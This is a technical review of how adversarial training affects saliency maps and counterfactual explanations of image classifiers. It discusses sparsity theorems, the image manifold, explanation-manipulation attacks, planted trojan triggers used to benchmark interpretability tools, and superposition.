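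Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training with an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights, at similar accuracy. The two gave almost equally sparse integrated gradients in linear models, but adversarial training gave much sparser ones in convolutional networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. A likely reason is that sparse weights don't guarantee a sparse gradient in a deep network. If every neuron keeps only ten inputs, a neuron three layers up can still depend on 1,000 pixels. Adversarial training perturbs the pixels themselves, so it penalises the gradient directly.

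### A theorem for two-layer networks

In October 2026, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They studied a close relative of adversarial training, which minimises the sum of three terms:

- the ordinary loss on the training images
- the average amount by which an attack within the budget $\varepsilon$ can push the output $f$ in the wrong direction
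- weight decay, a common penalty on the squared weights, with strength $\lambda$.

For certain loss functions, the first two terms together are exactly the adversarial training objective.

The theorem describes what happens as the training set and the hidden layer grow without limit while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero, slowly enough and in a fixed ratio $\lambda/\varepsilon \to \alpha$. The best solutions then approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. (Strictly, some subsequence of them does.) If several classifiers tie for the lowest loss, the limit is one that minimises

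$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\mu(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B},$$

where $\mu$ is the density of the data. The first term is the average sum of absolute values in the gradient, or roughly the total brightness of a saliency map. The second, the Barron norm, measures how large the weights of a two-layer network must be to represent $f$. For a linear classifier, the expression is just $\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2$.

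Adversarial training therefore acts as a tie-breaker in this limit. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane, where both labels are equally likely inside a central square, so the data don't determine where the decision boundary runs within it. Standard training drew a jagged boundary through the square. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks drew a boundary mostly parallel to the axes, so crossing it required changing only one of the two inputs. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks drew a smooth, roughly diagonal boundary that depended on both inputs.

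The theorem applies only loosely to the networks people use. It covers budgets that shrink to zero, whereas robust networks have fixed budgets and usually lose some accuracy. It also assumes that the data have positive density everywhere in the input space, while photographs occupy a tiny part of that space. Finally, it guarantees a small gradient on average, which doesn't ensure that any particular map is sparse.

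Lunk and colleagues therefore also measured sparsity in deeper networks. They counted the gradient values below a threshold, but this count rises whenever the whole gradient shrinks, which adversarial training causes anyway. Their better measure is Hoyer sparsity,

$$\frac{\sqrt d - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1},$$

which is 0 when all $d$ values of a gradient $g$ are equally large and 1 when only one differs from zero. The classifier with a hundred small weights scores 0.52. Halving all its weights leaves the score at 0.52, and removing the small ones raises it to 1.

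For two-layer networks that separate frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, the Hoyer sparsity of saliency maps was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay, and 0.20 after adversarial training. It also rose with the $\ell_\infty$ budget in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Training on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_2$ attacks did not raise it, and larger $\ell_2$ budgets lowered it slightly. This is good evidence for the penalty explanation, which predicts this difference between the norms. The maps are only approximately sparse, since very few gradient values are exactly zero.

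But sparsity can't explain in general why robust networks' gradients are recognisable. Engstrom and colleagues obtained some of the clearest pictures from networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, and Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from $\ell_2$-trained networks changed people's answers more effectively than those from $\ell_\infty$-trained ones.

### Gradients that resemble the image

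Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed that a robust network's gradient looks meaningful because it resembles the input image. They measure the alignment between the two as

$$\frac{|x^\top \nabla S_c(x)|}{\|\nabla S_c(x)\|_2}.$$

For a two-class linear classifier with score $w^\top x$ and no constant term, this is the $\ell_2$ distance from the image to the decision boundary. Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 3 and 4. If the weights are (0, 1), the distance is 4. If the weights equal the pixel values, (3, 4), the distance is 5, which is the largest that any weights can give.

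The same calculation gives a different answer for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because the distance is then $|w^\top x|/\|w\|_1$. Weights that copy the image give 25/7, or about 3.6, while (0, 1) gives 4. The most robust choice for this image now ignores the first pixel. So resemblance and sparsity may both come from pushing the boundary away, with the norm determining which one appears. (A real classifier has to serve many images at once, so its weights can't copy each of them.)

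Etmann and colleagues tested the idea on networks they made robust with a penalty on the loss gradient. The median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary on ImageNet, while on handwritten digits it rose and then levelled off. But across individual images, the two quantities were closely correlated only for the digits. On ImageNet they showed no visible correlation, and the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it.

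They attribute this to the constant terms in a ReLU network and to how far ImageNet networks are from linear. The explanation is incomplete, because it predicts that the images furthest from the decision boundary have the clearest maps, which was not the case for photographs. The measure also depends on how pixels are coded. A black pixel contributes nothing to the product of image and gradient if black is coded as 0, but it can contribute if black is coded as −0.5.

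### Gradients that stay close to natural images

A third explanation is based on the image manifold, the thin region of the input space that natural images occupy. A gradient describes a change from one plausible image to another if it points along the manifold, and a change that looks like noise if it points off it. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations* (2023) split attributions into a part along the manifold and a part off it, and found that the first looked meaningful and the second looked like noise.

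*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* measured how far adversarial examples lie from the manifold by training a generative model to compress and rebuild images, then taking the distance between each image and its rebuilt version. Adversarial examples for robust networks lay closer to the manifold than those for standard networks, and larger training budgets brought them closer still. The paper conjectures that a standard network's decision boundary tilts towards directions in which the data hardly vary, so the shortest way across it leads off the manifold, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. In the earlier example with one strong and one faint number, robust training likewise turned the gradient towards the line between the two class averages.

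*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* made this more precise. For very small random noise, the share of a network's response that comes from the off-manifold part of the noise equals the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. If the manifold runs along the first of two axes and the gradient is (3, 1), both shares are 1/10. This follows directly from the definition of a gradient, so what needs explaining is why robust training would shrink the off-manifold part in particular. A penalty on the gradient's length splits into two terms:

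$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2 = \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2 .$$

The network needs to respond to differences between real images in order to classify them, so reducing its sensitivity to those differences makes classification harder. It can become less sensitive to changes in directions where no training images differ without affecting how it classifies the training images.

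ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved as predicted. As the researchers strengthened the robust training, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold hardly changed. With stronger training, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The researchers also compared each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more typical. Similarity peaked at an intermediate level of robustness, whether the training used $\ell_2$ attacks, a gradient penalty or random noise.

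These experiments rely on a generative model to define what counts as a natural image. A model that compresses an image into a small set of numbers tends to lose fine detail, so "off the manifold" may partly mean "too fine for this model to reproduce". Ilyas and colleagues found that faint patterns in ordinary photographs predict the label. If so, those patterns belong to natural images, and removing them should reduce accuracy. The argument that the off-manifold part can be removed without reducing accuracy applies to noise but not to those patterns, and the measurements may not separate the two.

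### Where the explanations disagree

| Explanation | Gradient becomes | $\ell_2$ training | Stronger training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ penalty | Sparse | No added sparsity | Sparser |
| Distance to the boundary | Similar to the image | Strongest effect | More similar |
| Image manifold | Similar to a natural change | Works like other methods | Better, then worse |

The first two explanations can both be right, because they describe different properties. The second and third conflict over parts of the image that don't help to classify it. A gradient that copies the image would copy those parts too, whereas *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* proves that the gradient of the best possible classifier ignores anything unrelated to the label. On BlockMNIST, the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, not the uninformative square, which favours the manifold explanation.

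A network can have gradients that match the image without being very robust. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The network trained at 1/255 was as accurate as a standard one on unaltered images, at about 91%, but correctly labelled only 4.5% of images under an attack of 8/255, compared with 47.4% for the network trained at 8/255. The network trained at 1/255 still had gradients that matched the image, and large perturbations that looked like other classes.

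Aggarwal and colleagues judged these pictures by eye, but they also used networks to draw boxes around birds without training them on any boxes. The box was right for 60.4% of images with a standard ResNet-50, 77.9% with one trained at the smallest budget, and 69.9% with one trained at the largest. Lunk and colleagues likewise found sparser gradients at budgets so small that accuracy hardly changed.

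A little adversarial training is therefore enough to clean up a gradient. The manifold explanation accounts for this most naturally, since a network can lose its off-manifold sensitivity before anything else changes. The theorem of Lunk and colleagues is compatible with it as well, because it concerns vanishingly small budgets. In either case, a clean saliency map is no evidence that a network can withstand attacks of the usual size. (Causation may also run the other way. Ganz, Kawar and Elad, in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have such gradients, and this can make them more robust.)

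### Sparse maps and the features a network uses

If the penalty alone produces sparsity, a sparse map is weak evidence that the network uses features similar to the ones people use. Suppose a camera left a bright pixel in the corner of every dog photograph. A network that relied only on this pixel would have the sparsest possible map, and the map would be faithful, but the network would not be using any feature of the dog. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 could not hide the pixel, so adversarial training would not discourage its use.

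The penalty can also make a network discard features that people rely on. Suppose a hundred pixels on a dog's back all indicate "dog", and one is slightly more reliable than the rest. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks favours putting the weight on that one pixel, unless the others add information. The resulting map would accurately show that the network ignores most of the dog.

For some tasks, a faithful map should not be sparse. In photographs of many different classes, for example, the background often helps predict the label. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* acknowledges that even the best possible classifier would then have a gradient spread over the whole image.

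Lunk and colleagues also computed maps for the wrong class. They took the gradients of the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" scores on a photograph of a hummingbird. The standard network's maps were noise, and the robust networks' maps were again sparser and more structured. Such a map may correctly show where changing the image would affect the "tennis ball" score, but its sparsity and structure can't be evidence that the network has detected a tennis ball.

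Sharp saliency maps have misled researchers before. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* discusses two older methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, which modify the gradient as it passes back through the network. They produce crisp outlines, but later analysis proved that they partly reconstruct the input image regardless of the network's output.

### Changing the map but not the answer

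Attacks on explanations show more directly that a saliency map can be only weakly related to a prediction. According to *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024), Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2019 that an imperceptible change to an image can drastically alter its saliency map without changing the predicted class. One version of the attack lowers the saliency scores of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest.

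*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), by Dombrowski and colleagues, went further and made the map match any picture the attacker chose. With $A$ for the map, $T$ for the chosen picture and $S$ for the network's outputs, the search minimises

$$\|A(x+\delta)-T\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|S(x+\delta)-S(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The first term changes the explanation and the second holds the outputs in place.

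Dombrowski and colleagues proved an upper bound on how much the saliency map can change, which depends on the distance the image moves and the curvature of the surface on which the output stays constant. For example, let the output be the distance from the origin, $f(x)=\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$. The output stays constant along any circle around the origin, and the gradient points directly outwards. Moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 10 turns the gradient by about half a degree, while moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 0.1, which is much more curved, turns it by 57°.

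Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, called softplus, when computing the map, to avoid the sudden jumps in a ReLU network's gradient. This can reveal an important input that the ReLU gradient misses. In the earlier two-input example, the gradient for $x_2$ was 0 because a neuron was still switched off, and a moderately smooth softplus changes it to about −0.55. But the map then describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

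*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) found that perturbations designed only to alter the saliency maps of a standard ResNet-50 also altered its integrated gradients. The perturbations had less effect on SmoothGrad.

The manipulated maps are correct gradients, since each one shows how the output responds to tiny changes at that exact input. But the reason for the network's answer cannot be inferred from this local response, because an invisible change to the image altered the map and presumably left the reason the same.

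### What adversarial training does to stability

Adversarial training limits how much the output can change near an image. In deep networks, the saliency map can still be unstable, because a small gradient can change direction quickly. For single-layer networks, however, Chalasani and colleagues proved that adversarial training is equivalent to standard training with an added reward for stable integrated gradients.

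Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, examined this in March 2026. For a one-layer network $f(x)=H(w^\top x)$, they show that

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\| \le \sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\| ,$$

so maps are stable when the weights are small and the activation function $H$ bends gently. The bound is no help for a ReLU, whose slope jumps.

They then compared three kinds of network: standard, adversarially trained, and adversarially trained with a smoothing step that blurs the activations in an early layer. To measure input stability, they added random noise to an image, kept only cases where the predicted class stayed the same, and compared the maps before and after. Adversarial training made the maps more similar, and smoothing increased the similarity further. To measure output stability, they divided the relative change in the map by the change in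 the class scores, so a high value means the map changed a lot relative to the scores.

The table gives their results for plain saliency maps, in the order standard, adversarial, adversarial with smoothing. ImageNette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. "Sparsity" is the Gini index, which is higher for sparser maps. "Faithfulness" is how much performance drops when Rong and colleagues' method replaces the highest-scoring pixels, without retraining the model.

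| Dataset | Sparsity | Output-side instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser and more stable against noise, but less stable relative to the network's output. This last result may come from the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the output scores. If a perturbation changes the map by 10% in both a standard and a robust network, but changes the output scores by 1 in the standard network and 0.5 in the robust one, the robust network gets twice the instability only because its output is steadier. The measure also divides each pixel's change in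 saliency by its original saliency, so tiny changes to the many near-zero values in a sparse map count as large relative changes.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make the related argument in *Rethinking Robustness* that stability tests in general don't separate the weaknesses of the explanation method from those of the network. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made a network misclassify about half of the altered copies of an image. They propose comparing maps only between nearby inputs to which the network gives almost the same score. This would be a fairer way to compare standard and robust networks than a ratio.

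On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training made the maps much sparser without improving their scores in the faithfulness column. On CIFAR-10, a similar gain in sparsity came with a small gain in faithfulness. The faithfulness of integrated gradients improved more, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but not on Fashion-MNIST. Comparing these scores across networks is risky because removing pixels may affect one network more than another, regardless of which pixels are removed. Scoring randomly ranked pixels in each network would show how large this effect is.

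Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps for images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without telling them which network each map came from. The students scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave them enough information to understand the decision and on how much it made them trust the classification.

| Rating | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
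|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When participants saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the standard network's. Some described the adversarially trained network's maps as sharp but missing parts of the object.

The students could not know what each network relied on, so their ratings measure how convincing the maps were. Their trust rose by about a point on the five-point scale, while the measured faithfulness of the same kind of map barely changed. Cleaner maps could therefore lead people to trust explanations more than they should. If the students had been asked to predict how each network would respond when part of an image was removed, their answers would have shown whether they had learned anything true about the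 network from the maps.

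## Counterfactual images and searches restricted to readable changes

A saliency map shows which pixels affect a score, but people still have to guess what change would alter the network's answer. A counterfactual explanation shows one such change. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that it would have granted the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. For a photograph that a network labels "cat", a counterfactual is a similar picture that it labels "dog".

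The usual search minimises

$$r(x^*, x) + \lambda\,L(x, t),$$

where $x^*$ is the original image, $r$ measures the distance from it and $t$ is the target class. This is a targeted attack with a penalty on distance instead of a fixed perturbation budget. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, trace the formula to a 2017 article by Wachter and colleagues, who themselves called adversarial examples "counterfactuals by another name".

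Counterfactual images differ from adversarial examples in that they must look natural. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) defines both the same way, except that a counterfactual must fit the distribution of real data well and an adversarial example must fit it badly. A good fit doesn't guarantee a meaningful change, because a realistic photograph of a cat that the network labels "dog" would count as a counterfactual.

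Naturalness can also conflict with faithfulness. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) argues that counterfactuals should be both natural and faithful only for networks that have learned a plausible account of the data. A method that produces natural images for every network must therefore misrepresent some of them.

### A path measured by a robust network

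Zaher and colleagues aim to explain standard classifiers, and they use a robust network only to measure distance. Their method also needs a generator $g$ (StyleGAN2) that turns a latent code $z$, which is a list of numbers, into an image, and an encoder that finds the code for a given photograph.

The method looks for a whole path of images, with codes $z_0,\dots,z_T$, instead of a single one. The cost of the path is

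$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k w_k\,\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $h_k$ stands for the activations in layer $k$ of a ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, and $w_k$ is one divided by their number. Squaring makes sudden jumps expensive. With ten steps, covering a distance of 1 evenly adds up to 0.1 before the common factor, while a single jump adds up to 1. The cheapest path approximates a geodesic, the shortest route between two images under this measure.

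The search runs as follows:

1. Encode the original photograph as $z_0$ and a real photograph of the target class as $z_T$, and connect them with a straight line of codes.
2. Keep both ends fixed and adjust the codes between them for 200 steps to lower $E$. The classifier plays no part yet.
3. Release the far end and minimise $E + \lambda L(g(z_T),t)$ for 300 steps. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps.
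4. Every 50 steps, find the image on the path that is closest to the original and already has the target label. Make it the new end and fill in the path again.

The last step pulls the result back towards the original. When Zaher and colleagues started from 15 different dog photographs, the results for a given cat differed from one another about a fifth as much as random pairs of dog photographs do.

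They tested the method on animal faces (cats, dogs and wild animals), human faces and plant leaves, and compared it with four other searches over latent codes. The table gives the results for animals. "Realism" is the Fréchet Inception Distance, computed first with the usual network and then with a robust one. "Change" is LPIPS, a distance based on network activations and meant to approximate human judgement. "Margin" is positive if a robust network places the image closer to training images of the target class than to others.

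| Search | Realism (lower is better) | Change | Margin | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 18.5 / 50.1 | 0.85 | −0.48 | 98% |
| No distance term | 23.5 / 46.7 | 0.93 | −0.14 | 92% |
| Geometry from pixels | 12.9 / 37.8 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Geometry from the classifier | 12.7 / 28.3 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 94% |
| Robust geodesic | 8.3 / 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 95% |

The geodesic images score much better on these measures, but the comparison favours them. Only the geodesic search starts with a real photograph of the target class, so the far end of its path is already realistic. Two of the measures also rely on robust networks, as the search does, though not on the same one. No outside viewers judged the images. Giving the other searches the same photograph would show how much the robust measure contributes.

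### What the robust measure makes cheap

The formula for Zaher and colleagues' measure suggests that it penalizes brittle, noise-like changes very little, although they argue that it penalizes them heavily. A robust network hardly responds to faint patterns, so changing them barely moves its activations and adds almost no penalty.

Suppose a classifier's margin falls by $\delta_1 + 10\,\delta_2$, where $\delta_1$ is a change in the shape of an ear and $\delta_2$ is a change in a faint texture. If the search changes the classifier's answer while minimizing $w_1\delta_1^2 + w_2\delta_2^2$, then $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are in the ratio $1/w_1$ to $10/w_2$. With equal weights, the texture changes ten times as much as the ear. If the weights come from a robust network that responds a tenth as strongly to the texture as to the ear, then $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0.01$, and the texture changes a thousand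 times as much as the ear.

One of their own experiments supports this. When they kept $\lambda$ at 0.0001, so that the penalty on the path dominated, only 37% of the images kept the target label. Among images that kept it under every setting they tried, those from this run were much closer to the originals than those from the normal schedule (LPIPS 0.05 compared with 0.21) but less realistic (11.8 compared with 8.4). Images that barely differ from a cat but have the label "dog" may well be ordinary adversarial examples. Much of the naturalness therefore probably comes from the generator and the starting photograph. The robust measure does make the path smooth, but this doesn't ensure that the final image is meaningful.

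### Restricting the search with the network's own activations

An earlier method needs neither a generator nor a second network. Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, suspected that standard perturbations look meaningless partly because a small change to the pixels can grow enormously as it passes through the layers. They penalised this growth by minimising

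$$(M(x')-T)^2 + \lambda'\sum_{l}\|C^{(l)}(x')-C^{(l)}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2 ,$$

where $M$ is the lead of the original class, $T$ is a negative target for it, and $C^{(l)}$ stands for the activations in layer $l$ of the classifier being explained. The middle term keeps the image inside a "perceptual ball", a region in which those activations stay close to their original values.

In the example with the ear and the texture, this measure does penalize the brittle change heavily. If the classifier's activations respond ten times as strongly to the texture, then $w_2=100$, and the ear changes ten times as much as the texture.

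The perturbations remained invisible, so Elliott and colleagues showed where the image had changed with a blurred map of the squared differences. The penalty concentrated the changes on the object. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, boxes drawn from the maps missed the object 43% of the time, compared with 46% without the penalty and 44% for integrated gradients. In a test where a method must pick one point on an object, the penalty raised the success rate from 81.2% to 85.1%, while the best competing method reached 88.0%.

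Elliott and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on where the object is. They greyed out pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the average class score as they did so. The average was 0.07 with the penalty and 0.10 without it, which is better evidence of faithfulness, despite the usual problems with removing pixels. When they reset the network's layers to untrained values, from the last layer backwards, the maps drifted off the object and mostly disappeared. The maps therefore depend on what the network learned, unlike those of a simple edge detector.

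But the penalty can hide something the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues gave a similar warning about methods that make saliency maps look cleaner. In the example, the texture has ten times the effect of the ear per unit of change, yet a map of the changes would show mainly the ear.

### Accumulating one perturbation over many images

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, obtained visible patterns from standard networks by looking for a single perturbation that works on many photographs. They drew 256 ImageNet photographs from outside the target class and picked another image as a "seed". Each step combines the gradient for the seed with the average gradient for 31 of the photographs, then scales the perturbation back to an $\ell_2$ length of 10 if it is longer. A perturbation of that length can change every value in a 224 × 224 image by about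 6.6 levels out of 255. The search stops when the average probability of the target class reaches 0.8.

A second procedure sharpens the result. It feeds the perturbation itself into the network, finds the areas that strongly activate the last convolutional layer, multiplies the perturbation there by five and erases the rest. When Jalwana and colleagues alternated the two procedures for 300 steps, they saw shapes that suggested nails or centipedes. Different seeds gave different versions of the same object.

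Patterns specific to one photograph tend to cancel out in the average, much as patterns specific to one network did when Menn and colleagues averaged over many networks. Here all the gradients come from the network being explained, so the result is more informative about that network.

Jalwana and colleagues state that the method uses no outside assumptions about what images look like. It uses no generator or second network, but the sharpening favours compact patches over patterns spread across the image. They also judged the shapes by eye from selected examples. They conclude that the results greatly weaken the case that standard networks see differently from people. The results do suggest that such networks respond to some recognisable patterns, but they may also rely on unrecognisable ones.

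### Whether a visible feature belongs to the network

A generator can introduce features that the classifier ignores. Suppose a generator was trained on photographs in which dogs stand on grass and cats sit indoors, and changing one number in its latent code turns the animal into a dog and the floor into grass. If the classifier relies only on grass, the counterfactual will still show a convincing muzzle, which comes from the generator and has no effect on the classification.

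Undoing the change one part at a time would show which parts were needed. If the label stays "dog" after the cat's face is restored, the muzzle was not needed. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* proposes a related kind of image, the "affirmative example", which is a counterfactual with the critical features put back so that it regains its original class.

Another check is to explain two different networks with the same method, since any difference between the images must then come from the networks. Zaher and colleagues did this with the search that has no distance term, on standard and robust ResNet-50 classifiers of animals:

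| Search and classifier | Realism, usual network | Realism, robust network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distance term, standard | 25.4 | 39.7 | 0.89 |
| No distance term, robust | 13.2 | 16.6 | 0.41 |
| Robust geodesic, standard | 8.5 | 9.4 | 0.23 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the robust classifier itself makes the images more natural. The first and third rows show that the search method also matters, since the same kind of standard classifier produced the least realistic images with one search and the most realistic with another. The realism of the geodesic images therefore reveals little about that classifier.

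In his bachelor's thesis, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) made a similar comparison without a generator. His search used the explained network's own estimate of which inputs are typical of a class. He applied it to small networks for handwritten digits and California house prices, and stopped it either just past the decision boundary or once the gradient had almost vanished. The table gives the average distance from each result to the 100 nearest real examples of the target class, so lower values mean more plausible results. The two datasets use different scales.

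| Training | Digits, boundary | Digits, beyond | Houses, boundary | Houses, beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.437 | 0.390 | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| Weak adversarial | 0.416 | 0.262 | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| Medium adversarial | 0.411 | 0.236 | 1.22 | 2.88 |
| Strong adversarial | 0.412 | 0.221 | 1.20 | 2.76 |

For digits, robust training helped only a little at the boundary but a great deal beyond it. This fits the earlier evidence that searches give clearer pictures when they run well past the point where the answer changes. For house prices, however, the robust networks' results became less plausible beyond the boundary. The benefit may therefore depend on the kind of data, although the study tested only one small network design per dataset.

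### Attacks built from recognisable features

The computer scientist Stephen Casper has argued that adversarial examples are useful for interpreting networks. A saliency map can only explain inputs that someone already has, so it can't reveal a failure triggered by something missing from the dataset. An attack constructs new inputs, and if one fools the network, the network must associate something in it with the wrong class. But when the attack uses ordinary perturbations, people can't describe what that something is.

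Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, searched over the internal activations of the image generator BigGAN instead of over pixels. In the main version, BigGAN generates a patch covering a sixteenth of the image, and the search adjusts the patch until the classifier assigns the target class to many photographs, with the patch in many positions and under various distortions. A pattern that works across these conditions is more likely to reflect a general association than a quirk of one image.

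Patches that made a standard ResNet-50 label bees as flies contained coloured circles. This suggested that the network mislabels a bee as a fly when it is next to coloured balls, but the patches might instead have worked through patterns that people don't notice, which Casper and colleagues call "hidden motifs". To find out, they pasted a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The traffic light came from an ordinary photograph, so it contained no pattern created by a search. The network had given "bee" a probability of 55% before the change, and it gave "fly" 97% afterwards.

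This is a stronger test than judging the patch by eye because its prediction could have failed. But the researchers used up to ten natural images for most such attacks and displayed the six most successful results out of 50, so the examples show that the method can work but don't establish its success rate. The traffic light also has a dark casing and a particular outline, so pasting in plain coloured discs would have tested the circles more directly.

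Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, measured the success rate on a network with known flaws. They planted 12 "trojans" in a ResNet-50 by retraining it on a few altered or relabelled images, so that each trigger led to a particular wrong answer. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face; four were styles applied to the whole image; and four were objects, such as a fork, that occurred naturally in photographs.

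The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a pasted trigger. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than an edge detector did. They then used nine methods that create images without access to the trigger, and asked people to identify each trigger from eight options. A different group of 100 people saw each method's images, and another group saw the images from all nine methods. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

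The feature-level attacks were among the best methods, as was a variant that searches for natural images resembling the attack's patches. But none of the nine methods helped people find the right trigger more than half the time, and none worked for the styles. People did slightly better when shown all the results together than with any single method, though the difference was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues still suggest combining methods, because each makes different assumptions about what a feature looks like.

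Those assumptions can make a search miss a real feature as well as produce a false one. The trigger objects were deliberately not ImageNet classes, and a generator trained on few images of forks might be unable to produce one, even if the network responded strongly to forks. The task was also easier than finding a real flaw, because planted associations tend to be unusually strong and people chose from a list of answers. Repeating the survey with images from the network before the trojans were added would show whether the images lead people to pick triggers that aren't there.

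The benchmark is good evidence for Casper's claim that attacks can reveal flaws that people can name, but it also shows that the attacks are still unreliable. It doesn't test whether such flaws are easier to find in robust networks, because the trojans were in a standard network. To test that, one could plant the same triggers in an adversarially trained network and run a plain pixel search on both, so that no generator supplies the recognisable features.

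## Adversarial perturbations and the features inside the network

A perturbation that looks like noise may change the features inside the network in an interpretable way. Comparing a layer's activations before and after an attack could show which features the perturbation strengthened or weakened.

Early interpretability researchers found many neurons that responded to more than one kind of thing, including a well-known neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make it harder to compare adversarial perturbations with the features inside a network. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. This interference could also explain why small perturbations can change a network's output.

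### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two activations but has to carry evidence for three classes. The network can give each class a direction: (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−0.71, 0.71) for "truck". It multiplies each direction by the amount of evidence $a$ for that class and adds up the results. To get a class's score, it takes the dot product of the activations with that class's direction:

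$$\begin{aligned}
S_{\text{cat}} &= a_{\text{cat}} - 0.71\,a_{\text{truck}}\\
S_{\text{dog}} &= a_{\text{dog}} + 0.71\,a_{\text{truck}}\\
S_{\text{truck}} &= a_{\text{truck}} - 0.71\,a_{\text{cat}} + 0.71\,a_{\text{dog}}
\end{aligned}$$

Raising the evidence for a truck therefore also lowers the cat score and raises the dog score. This causes few errors as long as most images contain only one object. An image with truck evidence of 1 scores −0.71 for cat, 0.71 for dog and 1 for truck, so "truck" is still the highest score.

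An image might have evidence of 1 for a cat, 0.6 for a dog and 0 for a truck. The smallest $\ell_2$ change to the evidence that makes the cat and dog scores equal lowers "cat" by 0.1, raises "dog" by 0.1 and raises "truck" by 0.14. Both scores are then 0.8, and any further change in the same direction makes the network classify the image as a dog, although the evidence is still stronger for the cat (0.9) than for the dog (0.7). The largest change is to the truck evidence. If "truck" had its own third dimension, the attacker would have to make the evidence itself equal, at 0.8 for both animals.

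*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that the arrangement of feature directions matters as well as the number of dimensions. If the truck direction lay halfway between the other two, more evidence for a truck would raise both animals' scores equally, so the attack would not change that evidence.

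In a real layer, any two features may overlap only slightly, but there may be many of them. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, and an attacker can raise any feature by at most 0.05. Raising "dog" directly adds 0.05 to its score, while raising the other 100 features adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. Ordinary images activate few features at a time, so a network can filter out this interference by ignoring scores below a threshold, but the attacker's total may exceed that threshold. The attacker can also repeat this at every layer, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

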